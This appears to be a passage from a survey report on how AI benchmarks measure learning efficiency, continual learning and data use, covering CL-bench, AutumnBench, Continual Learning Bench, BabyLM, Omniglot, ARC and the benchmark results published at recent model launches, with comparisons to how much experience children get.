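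Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or reasoning about a simulated system. Finding a law in data is inductive reasoning, so these low scores may reflect weak reasoning rather than an inability to learn. *CLBench-V* (2026), a similar benchmark that includes charts, maps and photographs, has separate levels for finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. A model that fails at the first level has trouble reading the material, regardless of how well it can learn.

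Neither design measures how much material a model needs. In CL-bench, the model gets all the relevant documents and can refer to them throughout the task. A tester could draw a learning curve by supplying a grammar with 10, 50 and then 200 example sentences. Dou and colleagues also published no human scores. The experts who wrote the documents already know the answers, so Dou and colleagues suggest testing novices who get the same study time.

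### Exploring first, then taking a test

A learner with a manual doesn't have to decide what to find out. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested that skill with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble old video games, and others simulate things like plant growth. The learner explores a world without a goal or a score, can reset it at any time, and decides when to move on to the test. There are three kinds of test, making 129 tasks in all:

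- Predict the hidden part of a scene by choosing from six options.
- Notice when one of the world's rules changes.
- Reach a target arrangement of objects.

The learner knows which kind of test to expect but not the details. Exploration comes first, so unlike the action counts in ARC-AGI-3, the score doesn't combine moves spent finding out how a world works with moves spent completing a task. Seventeen of the worlds also involve chance, so a single trial in one of them may not show what an action does.

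The human baseline was about 90%, compared with 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.5% for OpenAI's o3. But the baseline is well above the average participant's score. About 20 people attempted each problem, from a pool of 517, and the researchers took the 80th-percentile score because paid volunteers vary in effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, five successes among 20 people were enough to give the human baseline full marks. The models had one attempt each. Their scores are probably out of date, because newer models have improved so much on ARC-AGI-3.

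The records of how people and models explored are more informative than the scores. People reset every world at least once, then tended to repeat nearly the same sequence of actions, like an experimenter changing one thing at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

People also triggered more of each world's rules at least once, 92.5% on average compared with 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 25.6% on the tests, so the rules it never saw in operation probably explain only part of its failure. Warrier and colleagues found that models often kept relying on the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after noticing that the test contradicted them.

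AutumnBench doesn't limit or score exploration, so a learner that needs 1,000 actions can earn the same mark as one that needs 50. Testers could fix this by ending exploration after a set number of actions. They should also test each model with no exploration, because some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Random guessing would score 17% on the hidden-scene problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.6%.

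### The same system with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI system's past attempts improve its later ones, which matters to people who use AI at work. It is unrelated to CL-bench, despite the similar name. It uses sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database's labels are deliberately obscure, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these that it leaves unused. If it remembers how the database works, later questions should take fewer queries.

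Asawa and colleagues tested each system both with its history and with a fresh start for every problem, and averaged the results over five runs per task. They then calculated:

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

For example, if a system saves 40% of its queries without a history and 60% with one, and the best possible result is 90%, its normalised gain is 20/50, or 40%. This is the normalised learning gain used for students, except that the score of a copy of the system without experience replaces the score on a test before practice. General skill with databases alone produces no gain, because it raises both scores.

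The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. In sales forecasting, the score with experience had risen by the third problem and stayed higher, but experience made very little difference in poker, software engineering and the study of disease outbreaks. Experts had judged the patterns in the disease data learnable, but the systems seemed to rely on misleading correlations.

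*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with longer sequences: 100 tasks in each of law, healthcare, finance, mathematics and office work. Three models worked through the tasks in order, with feedback after each one. Average scores were higher than with fresh starts in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. Overall, scores rose by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative gain of about 16%.

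Some of that improvement may come from learning which answer format the grader accepts. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%. Exact marking rejects correct answers in the wrong format, so a model could gain a lot by learning the format. This is still learning, and it is useful to an employer with strict templates, but it doesn't add medical knowledge.

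A sequence of tasks is not enough to isolate learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks based on professional work, each with five levels that a system must pass in order. In one task, an engineer maintains an ageing chip design, and later levels require the list of bug fixes compiled in the first level. Claude Opus 5 passed 42.2% of all levels, or 47.7% when it could revise failed work once after feedback. That difference combines the effects of the feedback and the second try, and a strong system might pass later levels using skills it already had. *Continual Learning Exam* states that measuring retained knowledge would require a matched run with the memory reset before each task.

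With one revision allowed, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.3%. This drop is roughly what one would expect if performance neither improved nor worsened from level to level, since a system with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would pass all five about 9.5% of the time. Later levels also have more requirements, so a flat pass rate could hide some learning, and the low five-level result does not by itself show that systems failed to build on experience.

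### Faster starts, similar finishes

Experience can save time without improving the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a solution. In one condition an agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem without them.

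Qin and colleagues scored both the final solution and the search for it. The search score is the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best result found so far. An agent whose final solution scores 80 has a search score of 64 if it found that solution after 6 minutes, and 40 if it took 15 minutes.

| Agent | Gain in search score from keeping its past | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
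| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

On average, agents that could draw on past attempts led by 24 points after a quarter of the allotted time and by about 1 point at the deadline. Scoring only the final solution would have shown a substantial benefit for just one agent in five.

Most of the benefit came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it could draw on its past attempts. Once the researchers removed the head start and adjusted for the quality of the first solution, past attempts gave none of the agents an advantage. The agents had learned how to begin, perhaps by reusing old code, but not how to improve a solution once they had one.

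The smaller gains in the table are uncertain because the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated some for GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the model's average gain.

They also tested whether the content of an agent's notes mattered. In one sequence, every problem began in a new session, and the agents received notes from earlier problems in the sequence, notes from an unrelated sequence, or none. The unrelated notes served as a control, because if they help as much as the relevant ones, the benefit doesn't come from what the agent learned about the problem. Relevant notes gave three of the four agents better first solutions but lower search scores, and Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. Neither kind of note had a consistent advantage in the final results. One short sequence is too little evidence to determine whether the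 content matters, but other studies could easily use the same control.

### Transfer, interference and forgetting

Some very specific notes in that experiment did harm by leading Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Psychologists and AI researchers use "transfer" to mean the effect of learning one task on performance at another, which can be positive or negative. Interference occurs when learning one thing disrupts the learning or memory of another. Forgetting is the loss of something once learned, whatever the cause.

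To measure these effects, a tester has to check an agent's performance on both tasks at several points. For example, the agent might learn to process expense claims under one company's rules and then under another's.

| Test | Before any practice | After learning company A's rules | After then learning company B's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's claims | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| Company B's claims | 20% | 35% | 75% |

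Learning A's rules raised the agent's score on B's claims from 20% to 35% before it had practised on any of them, a positive transfer of 15 points. Its score on A's claims later fell 15 points through forgetting, from 80% to 65%. The average final score, 70%, does not measure either effect.

The table doesn't show why the agent forgot. To find out, the tester needs a copy of the agent that learns A's rules and then spends the same period on unrelated work. If that copy still scores 80%, learning B's rules probably interfered with the agent's memory of A's. Another copy could learn only B's rules. If it reached 85% after the same practice, then knowing A's rules had helped the agent start on B's claims but lowered its final score on them by 10 points.

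Interference can be severe in neural networks. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts a 1989 finding that training a network on a new task could overwrite what it had learned before, because both tasks used the same weights. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Remedies include mixing old examples into the new training and limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

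A model with fixed weights can't forget in this way, but its history can still mislead it. Halfway through the database questions in Continual Learning Bench, some table names and column formats change, so a system has to discard part of what it has learned and keep the rest. Asawa and colleagues often saw models keep relying on mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

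Each system's gain has two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when only older knowledge can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the system can also learn from the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with written notes had the most stability, while GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost none.

Despite its name, stability is closer to a measure of transfer than of retention. It shows whether old knowledge helps under new conditions. To check whether the system can still handle the old conditions, a tester would have to return to the earlier problems. *Continual Learning Exam* allows this, since testers can repeat tasks or alternate between them, but its main experiment runs through the tasks once in a fixed order.

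### Full histories, notes and weight updates

A system can keep its whole history in context, write notes, retrieve selected memories or change its weights. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than systems built to manage memory. Their normalised gains support this less clearly than their summary suggests:

| Model | Full history | Its own notes | Automatically retrieved memories |
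|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Retrieval matched the full history for GPT-5.4 at about the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes. The margins of error are several points wide. One elaborate memory system did badly, as GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with it at more than three times the cost of keeping the full history.

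Guan and colleagues found that models given retained context and feedback scored about the same on average whether or not they also maintained a library of written skills. Across two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 with fresh starts, 0.585 with retained context and feedback, and 0.582 with the library added. The library usually helped with exact answers and fixed procedures, while context alone usually did better on open-ended questions. A written procedure may make a model too quick to reuse an old solution. Writing more skills didn't help either. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often.

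Full histories do well in these results partly because the sequences are short. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have only tens of problems each, although a problem can involve many steps. An agent that works for months will build up more history than any context window can hold. Good notes should matter more then, but these benchmarks are too short to test that.

None of these comparisons includes a system that changes its weights. Dou and colleagues argue that learning from context is a better way to specialise a model, because further training is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting. In the experiments described earlier, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context worked better than weight updates, and Dennis and colleagues found that weight updates worked better than repeated summaries.

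These two findings are compatible. Keeping relevant experience in the context works well while it fits, and updating the weights becomes more attractive when it no longer does. Notes are also much easier to correct than weights when facts change, because a system can delete the line that gives a table's old name. A fair test would give both methods the same experience and amount of computation, continue well past the context limit, and then return to the first tasks.

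### Does it count if it disappears?

People disagree about whether a model has learned anything if it masters a fictional legal code during one conversation but retains none of it in the next.

One reason to say yes is that the definition of learning efficiency doesn't require the gain to last. Someone who learns their way around a hotel over a weekend has still learned it, even if they've forgotten it a year later. Google DeepMind's framework takes this view and treats the later loss as a failure of memory. The loss may also have little to do with the model, since an operator can restore everything by saving the conversation and reloading it the next day.

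One argument against counting this as learning is that the model can still read the legal code as it answers. A traveller who looks up every sentence in a phrasebook hasn't learned the language, even if the conversation goes well. Learning also normally means a change in the learner, and a model with fixed weights and no saved notes begins its thousandth session exactly as it began its first. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the Center for AI Safety's test.

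The phrasebook objection is strong when the answer is written in the material, but much weaker when the model has to infer something nobody wrote down, such as how a grid world behaves, and use it on a new problem. That should count as learning, even if it lasts only an hour. It isn't continual learning, though, because that requires the system to keep what it has learned.

To measure both what a system learns from new material and what it retains, a tester can set new problems at the end of the learning session and comparable ones in a fresh session, where the system has only what it saved. Giving a third set to a copy that never saw the material would show how much of either score came from prior knowledge.

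## Learning from limited training data

Most of the AI benchmarks described so far test models that have already finished pretraining. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the trillions of words it was trained on. To measure learning efficiency over a system's whole training, a tester has to limit the training data or at least record how much there was. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition begun in 2023, has entrants train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears.

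### Where the word limits come from

The competition's Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases these limits on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. The smaller limit corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years of life.

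Estimates of how many words children hear vary widely. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month and a lower figure of 100,000. A child would take just over eight years to hear 100 million words at the higher rate and about 83 years at the lower one.

The organisers supply a corpus of conversations with children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified Wikipedia articles, but entrants may substitute other text. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that researchers have never agreed on what a realistic mixture would be. Transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text. Two-thirds came from educational web pages and text that another language model had written.

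Models usually train on the same text several times. The first two BabyLM rounds didn't limit this, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of repetitions as implausible as a model of childhood. Since 2025, a model on the leaderboard may train on at most 100 million words in the Strict-Small track and 1 billion in Strict, counting repeats. A Strict model can therefore still train on about ten times as many words as a child hears by age 12, although children may also replay in memory some of what they hear.

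Entrants also submit copies of their model saved at set points in training, starting with one every million words up to 10 million. Testers can use these copies to plot a learning curve, which few AI benchmarks allow.

The rules let entrants use a bigger model to write or correct text for the smaller one. That text counts towards the limit, but the much larger body of text that the bigger model learned from does not.

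### Good grammar, little knowledge of the world

The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Individual adults score close to 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

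Results from 2026 are much weaker on tests that require more than grammar. The table compares the organisers' GPT-2 baseline in the Strict track with the best model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026). That model ranked sixth of 55 entries when the paper was written.

| Test | What the model has to judge | GPT-2 baseline | Sixth-ranked model | Random guessing |
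|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Which sentence is grammatical | 74.7% | 79.5% | 50% |
| EWoK | What is plausible in a given situation | 54.4% | 59.5% | 50% |
| COMPS | Which properties a new kind of thing inherits | 55.9% | 59.2% | 50% |
| Entity tracking | What a box contains after several moves | 16.9% | 20.9% | About 20% |
| GlobalPIQA | Which everyday physical action makes sense | 36.6% | 36.2% | 37.5% |

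The 59.5% on EWoK was the highest score of any Strict entry at the time. A model trained on as many words as a 12-year-old has heard can therefore learn a good deal of grammar but very little about what happens to objects when people move them.

BLiMP may also overstate how well models have learned grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a harder test of constructions that children seldom hear. On the test's items about forming questions, models did little better than chance even when trained on more text. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, the best early entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

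More training text helps, but not in proportion to the amount added. Ten times as much text raised the GPT-2 baseline's BLiMP score from 65.2% to 74.7%. Small models trained on conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia, so the kind of text mattered less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models don't learn the way children do.

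On 8 September 2026, the highest overall score in Strict-Small was 42.25. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, developed the winning model. The overall score is the average of nine measures, including how well a model's word probabilities predict people's reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. The separate scores are more informative because the average isn't a percentage of anything. For instance, Brasoveanu and colleagues' best model tended slightly to learn words in the opposite order from children.

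### How many more words do large models read?

Companies often keep the size of their training data secret. In 2023, Frank cited a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion tokens for one commercial model, or about 2.7 trillion words at the usual conversion of three words to four tokens. By 2025, the largest training datasets exceeded 10 trillion words. The table shows both totals divided by Frank's estimates of how many words people hear and read.

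| Person | Words so far | Ratio for the 2023 model | Ratio for 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 450,000 | 1.7 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 45,000 | 170,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 90,000 | 330,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 7,000 | 25,000 |

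Against BabyLM's limit of 100 million words, 10 trillion is 100,000 times as many.

These ratios are based on how much text the models received, not how much they needed to match a person's command of one language. A large model's training text also covers law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That comparison would be fair only if ChatGPT had needed all its training text to learn what a child knows of one language.

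In the BabyLM results, models that read 100 million words up to ten times get most of the way to adult performance on the grammar tested by BLiMP. At equal skill in this grammar, the gap between the amount of language models and people need is therefore probably closer to tenfold than to 100,000-fold. Nobody has found how much text a model needs to match a young child at forming questions or keeping track of objects, but it is clearly more than 100 million words.

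### One drawing of an unfamiliar letter

Omniglot tests learning from a single example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced it in 2015 with 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person or program sees one drawing of a new character and must pick out the same character from 20 in that alphabet, all drawn by someone else. People were wrong about 4.5% of the time, and a program the researchers had designed for the task was wrong 3.3% of the time.

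Four other tasks required more than recognition:

- dividing a character into strokes
- drawing a new example of it
- inventing a character that would fit a given alphabet
- inventing one without that constraint

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reported notable progress on recognition but less on the other four tasks. Many researchers had also made the recognition test easier. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) explains that most studies mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from the same alphabet. By 2024, neural networks were nearly perfect at recognition, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024).

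The "one example" in these results refers to the experience a system gets with each new character. Before the test, it can study about 19,000 drawings from 30 other alphabets. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* argues that a true test of learning from one example should allow no earlier training. This rule is reasonable for comparing programs, but no human adult could meet it, because people in the study had been reading and writing since childhood. When earlier practice is allowed, Omniglot shows that both people and machines can use past experience with characters to learn a new one quickly, but it doesn't show which of them needed less experience overall.

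### Training from scratch on about a thousand puzzles

Some small networks learn to solve ARC's grid puzzles without pretraining on language, so researchers can list nearly all of their training data. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The model guesses an answer, then revises it over up to 16 rounds. It trained on public ARC puzzles, a related set called ConceptARC and the demonstrations from the test puzzles, along with about 1,000 rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of each puzzle.

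In 2026, Vakde matched this performance with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 result took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and cost 67 cents, including training. Vakde used about a thousand puzzles from similar sources and made far fewer altered copies of them than for an earlier version of the model. The network also trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations, but not on their answers.

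Vakde's network learned from all the test puzzles together, whereas a person solves them one at a time. Critics called this unrealistic, and Vakde accepts that they have a point. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. ARC Prize reports the same 20% score for CompressARC, the very small network that starts from scratch on each puzzle. More than half of the original score therefore seems to depend on experience with other puzzles.

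Even these networks rely on knowledge from their developers. Training on altered copies of a grid teaches a network that a rule still works when the grid is rotated, which the programmer already knew. In Chollet's terms, that is a prior supplied by the developer, and Vakde regrets having had to use it. Vakde objects to describing the Tiny Recursive Model as having 7 million parameters, because the model also has more than 100 million trained weights for its stored representations.

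The best pretrained systems solve far more puzzles than either small network. Vakde wants the leaderboard to show the two groups separately. This would be a clear improvement, because a score of 44% after training on a thousand known puzzles is more informative about learning efficiency than 90% after training on an unknown quantity of text and practice puzzles.

### Does pretraining count as experience?

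In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz call children's ability to become fluent with so little exposure the central mystery of language learning. They argue that language models don't explain it, because the models need several orders of magnitude more data. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) describes babies as much faster as well as more efficient. Children do use far fewer words, but they aren't faster in calendar time, since they take years to become fluent and companies train large models in months.

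One reply is that a word count leaves out most of a child's experience. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* argues that the count omits the language children produce themselves. This can't explain much of the gap, because even if children said as many words as they heard, the ratio would only halve, from 170,000 to 85,000.

Sight makes a much bigger difference. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would receive about 100 terabytes through one eye by age five. Ten trillion words, at about six bytes each, take up 60 terabytes. By this measure, the five-year-old has had more data than the model, even before counting sound, touch and movement.

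However, Chollet's formula counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. Much of what the eye sends to the brain is repetitive, and most of it has nothing to do with grammar. Children born blind also become fluent speakers, so 100 terabytes of visual data can't be necessary for learning a language. Sight and touch are much more relevant to questions about boxes, spills and tools. A five-year-old has handled thousands of objects, so comparing her with a text-only model on these questions is unfair if only words are counted as training data.

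BabyLM has so far produced little evidence that adding images or interaction to text training helps. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. But few teams tried these approaches, and captioned photographs provide much less than the everyday experience of living with other people.

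The other reply is that people inherit a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, so it is unfair to count all of it as learning. Frank lists inherited knowledge or constraints among possible reasons children need so little data.

Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from examples in their context. They cite research suggesting that the internal mechanism for this develops only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can learn the rules of a new board game after hearing a tiny fraction as much language. This is some evidence that pretraining builds a general ability to learn, which children get partly from their genes.

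But this can account for only a small part of pretraining. Five billion tokens is less than 0.05% of 10 trillion words, although a stronger ability to learn from context may need much more. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain anything like a library's worth of text. A baby born in Seoul and raised in Lisbon, for instance, has to learn Portuguese from the people around her. A model acquires its Portuguese during pretraining, as the child does during childhood, so this part of pretraining should count as experience.

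Anyone who counts evolution as part of a person's training should also count the decades of research behind a model's design, including the failed experiments. Nobody knows how to convert either into an equivalent number of words. It is more practical to report each learner's own experience and describe what it started with.

The result of the comparison depends on what the tester counts:

| Experience counted | Five-year-old | Large language model | Result |
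|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6 to 60 million | 10 trillion | The child uses far less |
| Raw data, including sight | At least 100 terabytes | About 60 terabytes of text | Similar amounts |
| Only what follows the start of a new task | A few examples or attempts | A few examples or attempts | Depends on the task |

Counting experience only from the start of a new task is the most favourable method for large models, because it treats all their pretraining as prior knowledge. Measured this way, a model can match or beat successful adults, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. The method is the least favourable for BabyLM models, which can hardly learn from a few examples of a new task, although they train on about 100,000 times fewer words than a large model.

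## Coverage compared, and what current systems are tested on

Developers run dozens of reasoning tests on their leading models but only about one test of learning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published 34 capability results, and only the ARC-AGI-3 score reflected how much experience the model needed. More varied tests of learning exist, but none combines a measure of experience, coverage of many kinds of work and a comparison with people.

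### What each test covers

In this table, a test gets a "yes" for experience if it measures how much experience a learner uses or compares results with and without that experience. A test that fixes the amount of experience, as the ARC grid puzzles do, gets a "partly". A test gets a "yes" for priors if it uses a control run, invented material or a limit on training to separate new learning from old knowledge, even if the systems compared don't start with equal knowledge. A test gets a "yes" for retention only if it tests the learner after a delay or in a new session.

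| Test or framework | Counts or varies experience | Controls for priors | Checks retention | Tests reasoning | Covers many domains | Compares with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks in human intelligence tests | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Raven's matrices | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
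| Center for AI Safety's AGI score | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's framework (a plan) | Not specified | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GDPval | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR's time horizons | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| CL-bench | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutumnBench | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
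| Continual Learning Bench | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| ContinualSkillBench | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continual AutoResearch | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Continual Learning Exam | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| BabyLM | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Omniglot | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |

ARC-AGI-3 is the only AI test here with a full "yes" for both experience and a comparison with people, and it uses only one kind of game. Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench cover several professional fields, but they compare each model with a copy of itself that has no history. GDPval and METR compare models with skilled workers but don't measure how either acquired the skill. So nobody can yet say whether a current model needs more practice than a person to learn bookkeeping or contract law.

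Differences in coverage help explain why people disagree about whether the same model is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance, and not under definitions based on skill acquisition, on the CHC model or on Google DeepMind's levels. The paper adds that "better than the average human" leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. In a test of learning, the phrase also leaves the amount of practice unstated.

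### Abilities that few tests measure

Google DeepMind's researchers named learning among the large gaps in existing benchmarks. None of the AI tests in the table measures learning by watching, for example. An ARC demonstration shows a grid before and after a change, but doesn't show anyone making the change. To measure this kind of learning, a tester could record someone using an invented accounting program, show the recording to one copy of a model, and see whether that copy needs fewer attempts to learn the program than a copy that hasn't seen the recording.

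Motor skill is also absent, although people have begun testing language models on robots. AA-Robotics, a research preview from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores measure performance, but measuring motor learning would require having a model repeat a movement many times and plotting its improvement, as psychologists did when H.M. practiced mirror tracing.

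Players of ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench decide what to try next, but only within a small world the tester chose. They never have to decide which of several skills is worth learning, or whether to stop and ask someone. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but none of the model's 34 results measures this. A test could give an agent five manuals and time to study two of them before an unfamiliar job, then score both its choice of manuals and its work.

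Retention over weeks is almost untested. The longest period covered by any of the AI tests is a week's worth of experiences, in the Center for AI Safety's memory tasks, and the published scores on those are for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's coding software, Codex, has since started letting Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search what came before, because a summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. The launch results don't include a test of whether those notes improve later work. The two long-context results, 100% and 96.3%, are for the easier task of picking out the right one of eight similar items in up to a million tokens of text that is still in the context.

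### Sorting the launch results

Astra's 34 results fall into these groups, leaving out six more on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend).

| What the benchmark mainly measures | Number of results | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, including coding and cybersecurity | 20 | OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, ExploitGym |
| Expert knowledge and problem solving | 7 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
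| Finding items in a long context | 2 | Two lengths of OpenAI's MRCR |
| Finding a rule from a few examples | 2 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game by playing | 1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Combined indices | 2 | Two from Artificial Analysis |

How to classify the tests is a matter of judgement. Someone who regards the grid puzzles as tests of learning would count three of the 34 results in that category. An agent that fixes code in an unfamiliar repository also has to learn something about it, though its score doesn't show how much. By contrast, almost every test in the table requires some reasoning.

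The rows aren't 34 independent tests either. FrontierCode, ExploitBench and MRCR each appear twice, in different versions.

One of those pairs uses ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that the flaws had appeared in models' training data, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain all of the decline, because the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Still, Astra's perfect score on the older flaws was a poor guide to its performance on newer ones.

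Companies have highlighted similar results for newer models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists six benchmarks from the November announcement, including tests of legal assignments, multistep professional work and code. The Vals Science Index comes closest to testing learning. Models must interpret real biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works, so they have to gather some of their own evidence. The experimental part would test learning efficiency if the score fell with each extra experiment.

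System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, have a different purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which here means doing AI research that could speed up the development of better models. A model could excel at this research without retaining anything it learned from one day to the next.

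Anthropic's launch comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 has 15 score lines, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The tests Franzen describes cover coding, business automation, other office work, cybersecurity and protein design. Franzen suggests the model is worth its price for jobs such as moving an unfamiliar codebase to new software, in which it would have to learn as it went. But FrontierCode 2.0, on which Fable scored 49.1%, measures only whether the finished code is good enough to merge into a real project.

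The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have scores on ARC-AGI-3, so current systems are tested on both reasoning and learning. But the evidence about their learning comes almost entirely from one family of games. The studies of learning from documents, work histories and open exploration all used older models.

### What goes into the combined indices

Independent evaluators often combine many benchmarks into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is among the most quoted, and its January 2026 version had ten components. One was Humanity's Last Exam, and the others tested professional tasks based on GDPval, customer service for a telephone company, work in a computer terminal, scientific programming, questions about long documents, factual recall, following instructions, graduate-level science, and research physics. None of the ten measured how much experience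 a model used or compared its performance with and without practice.

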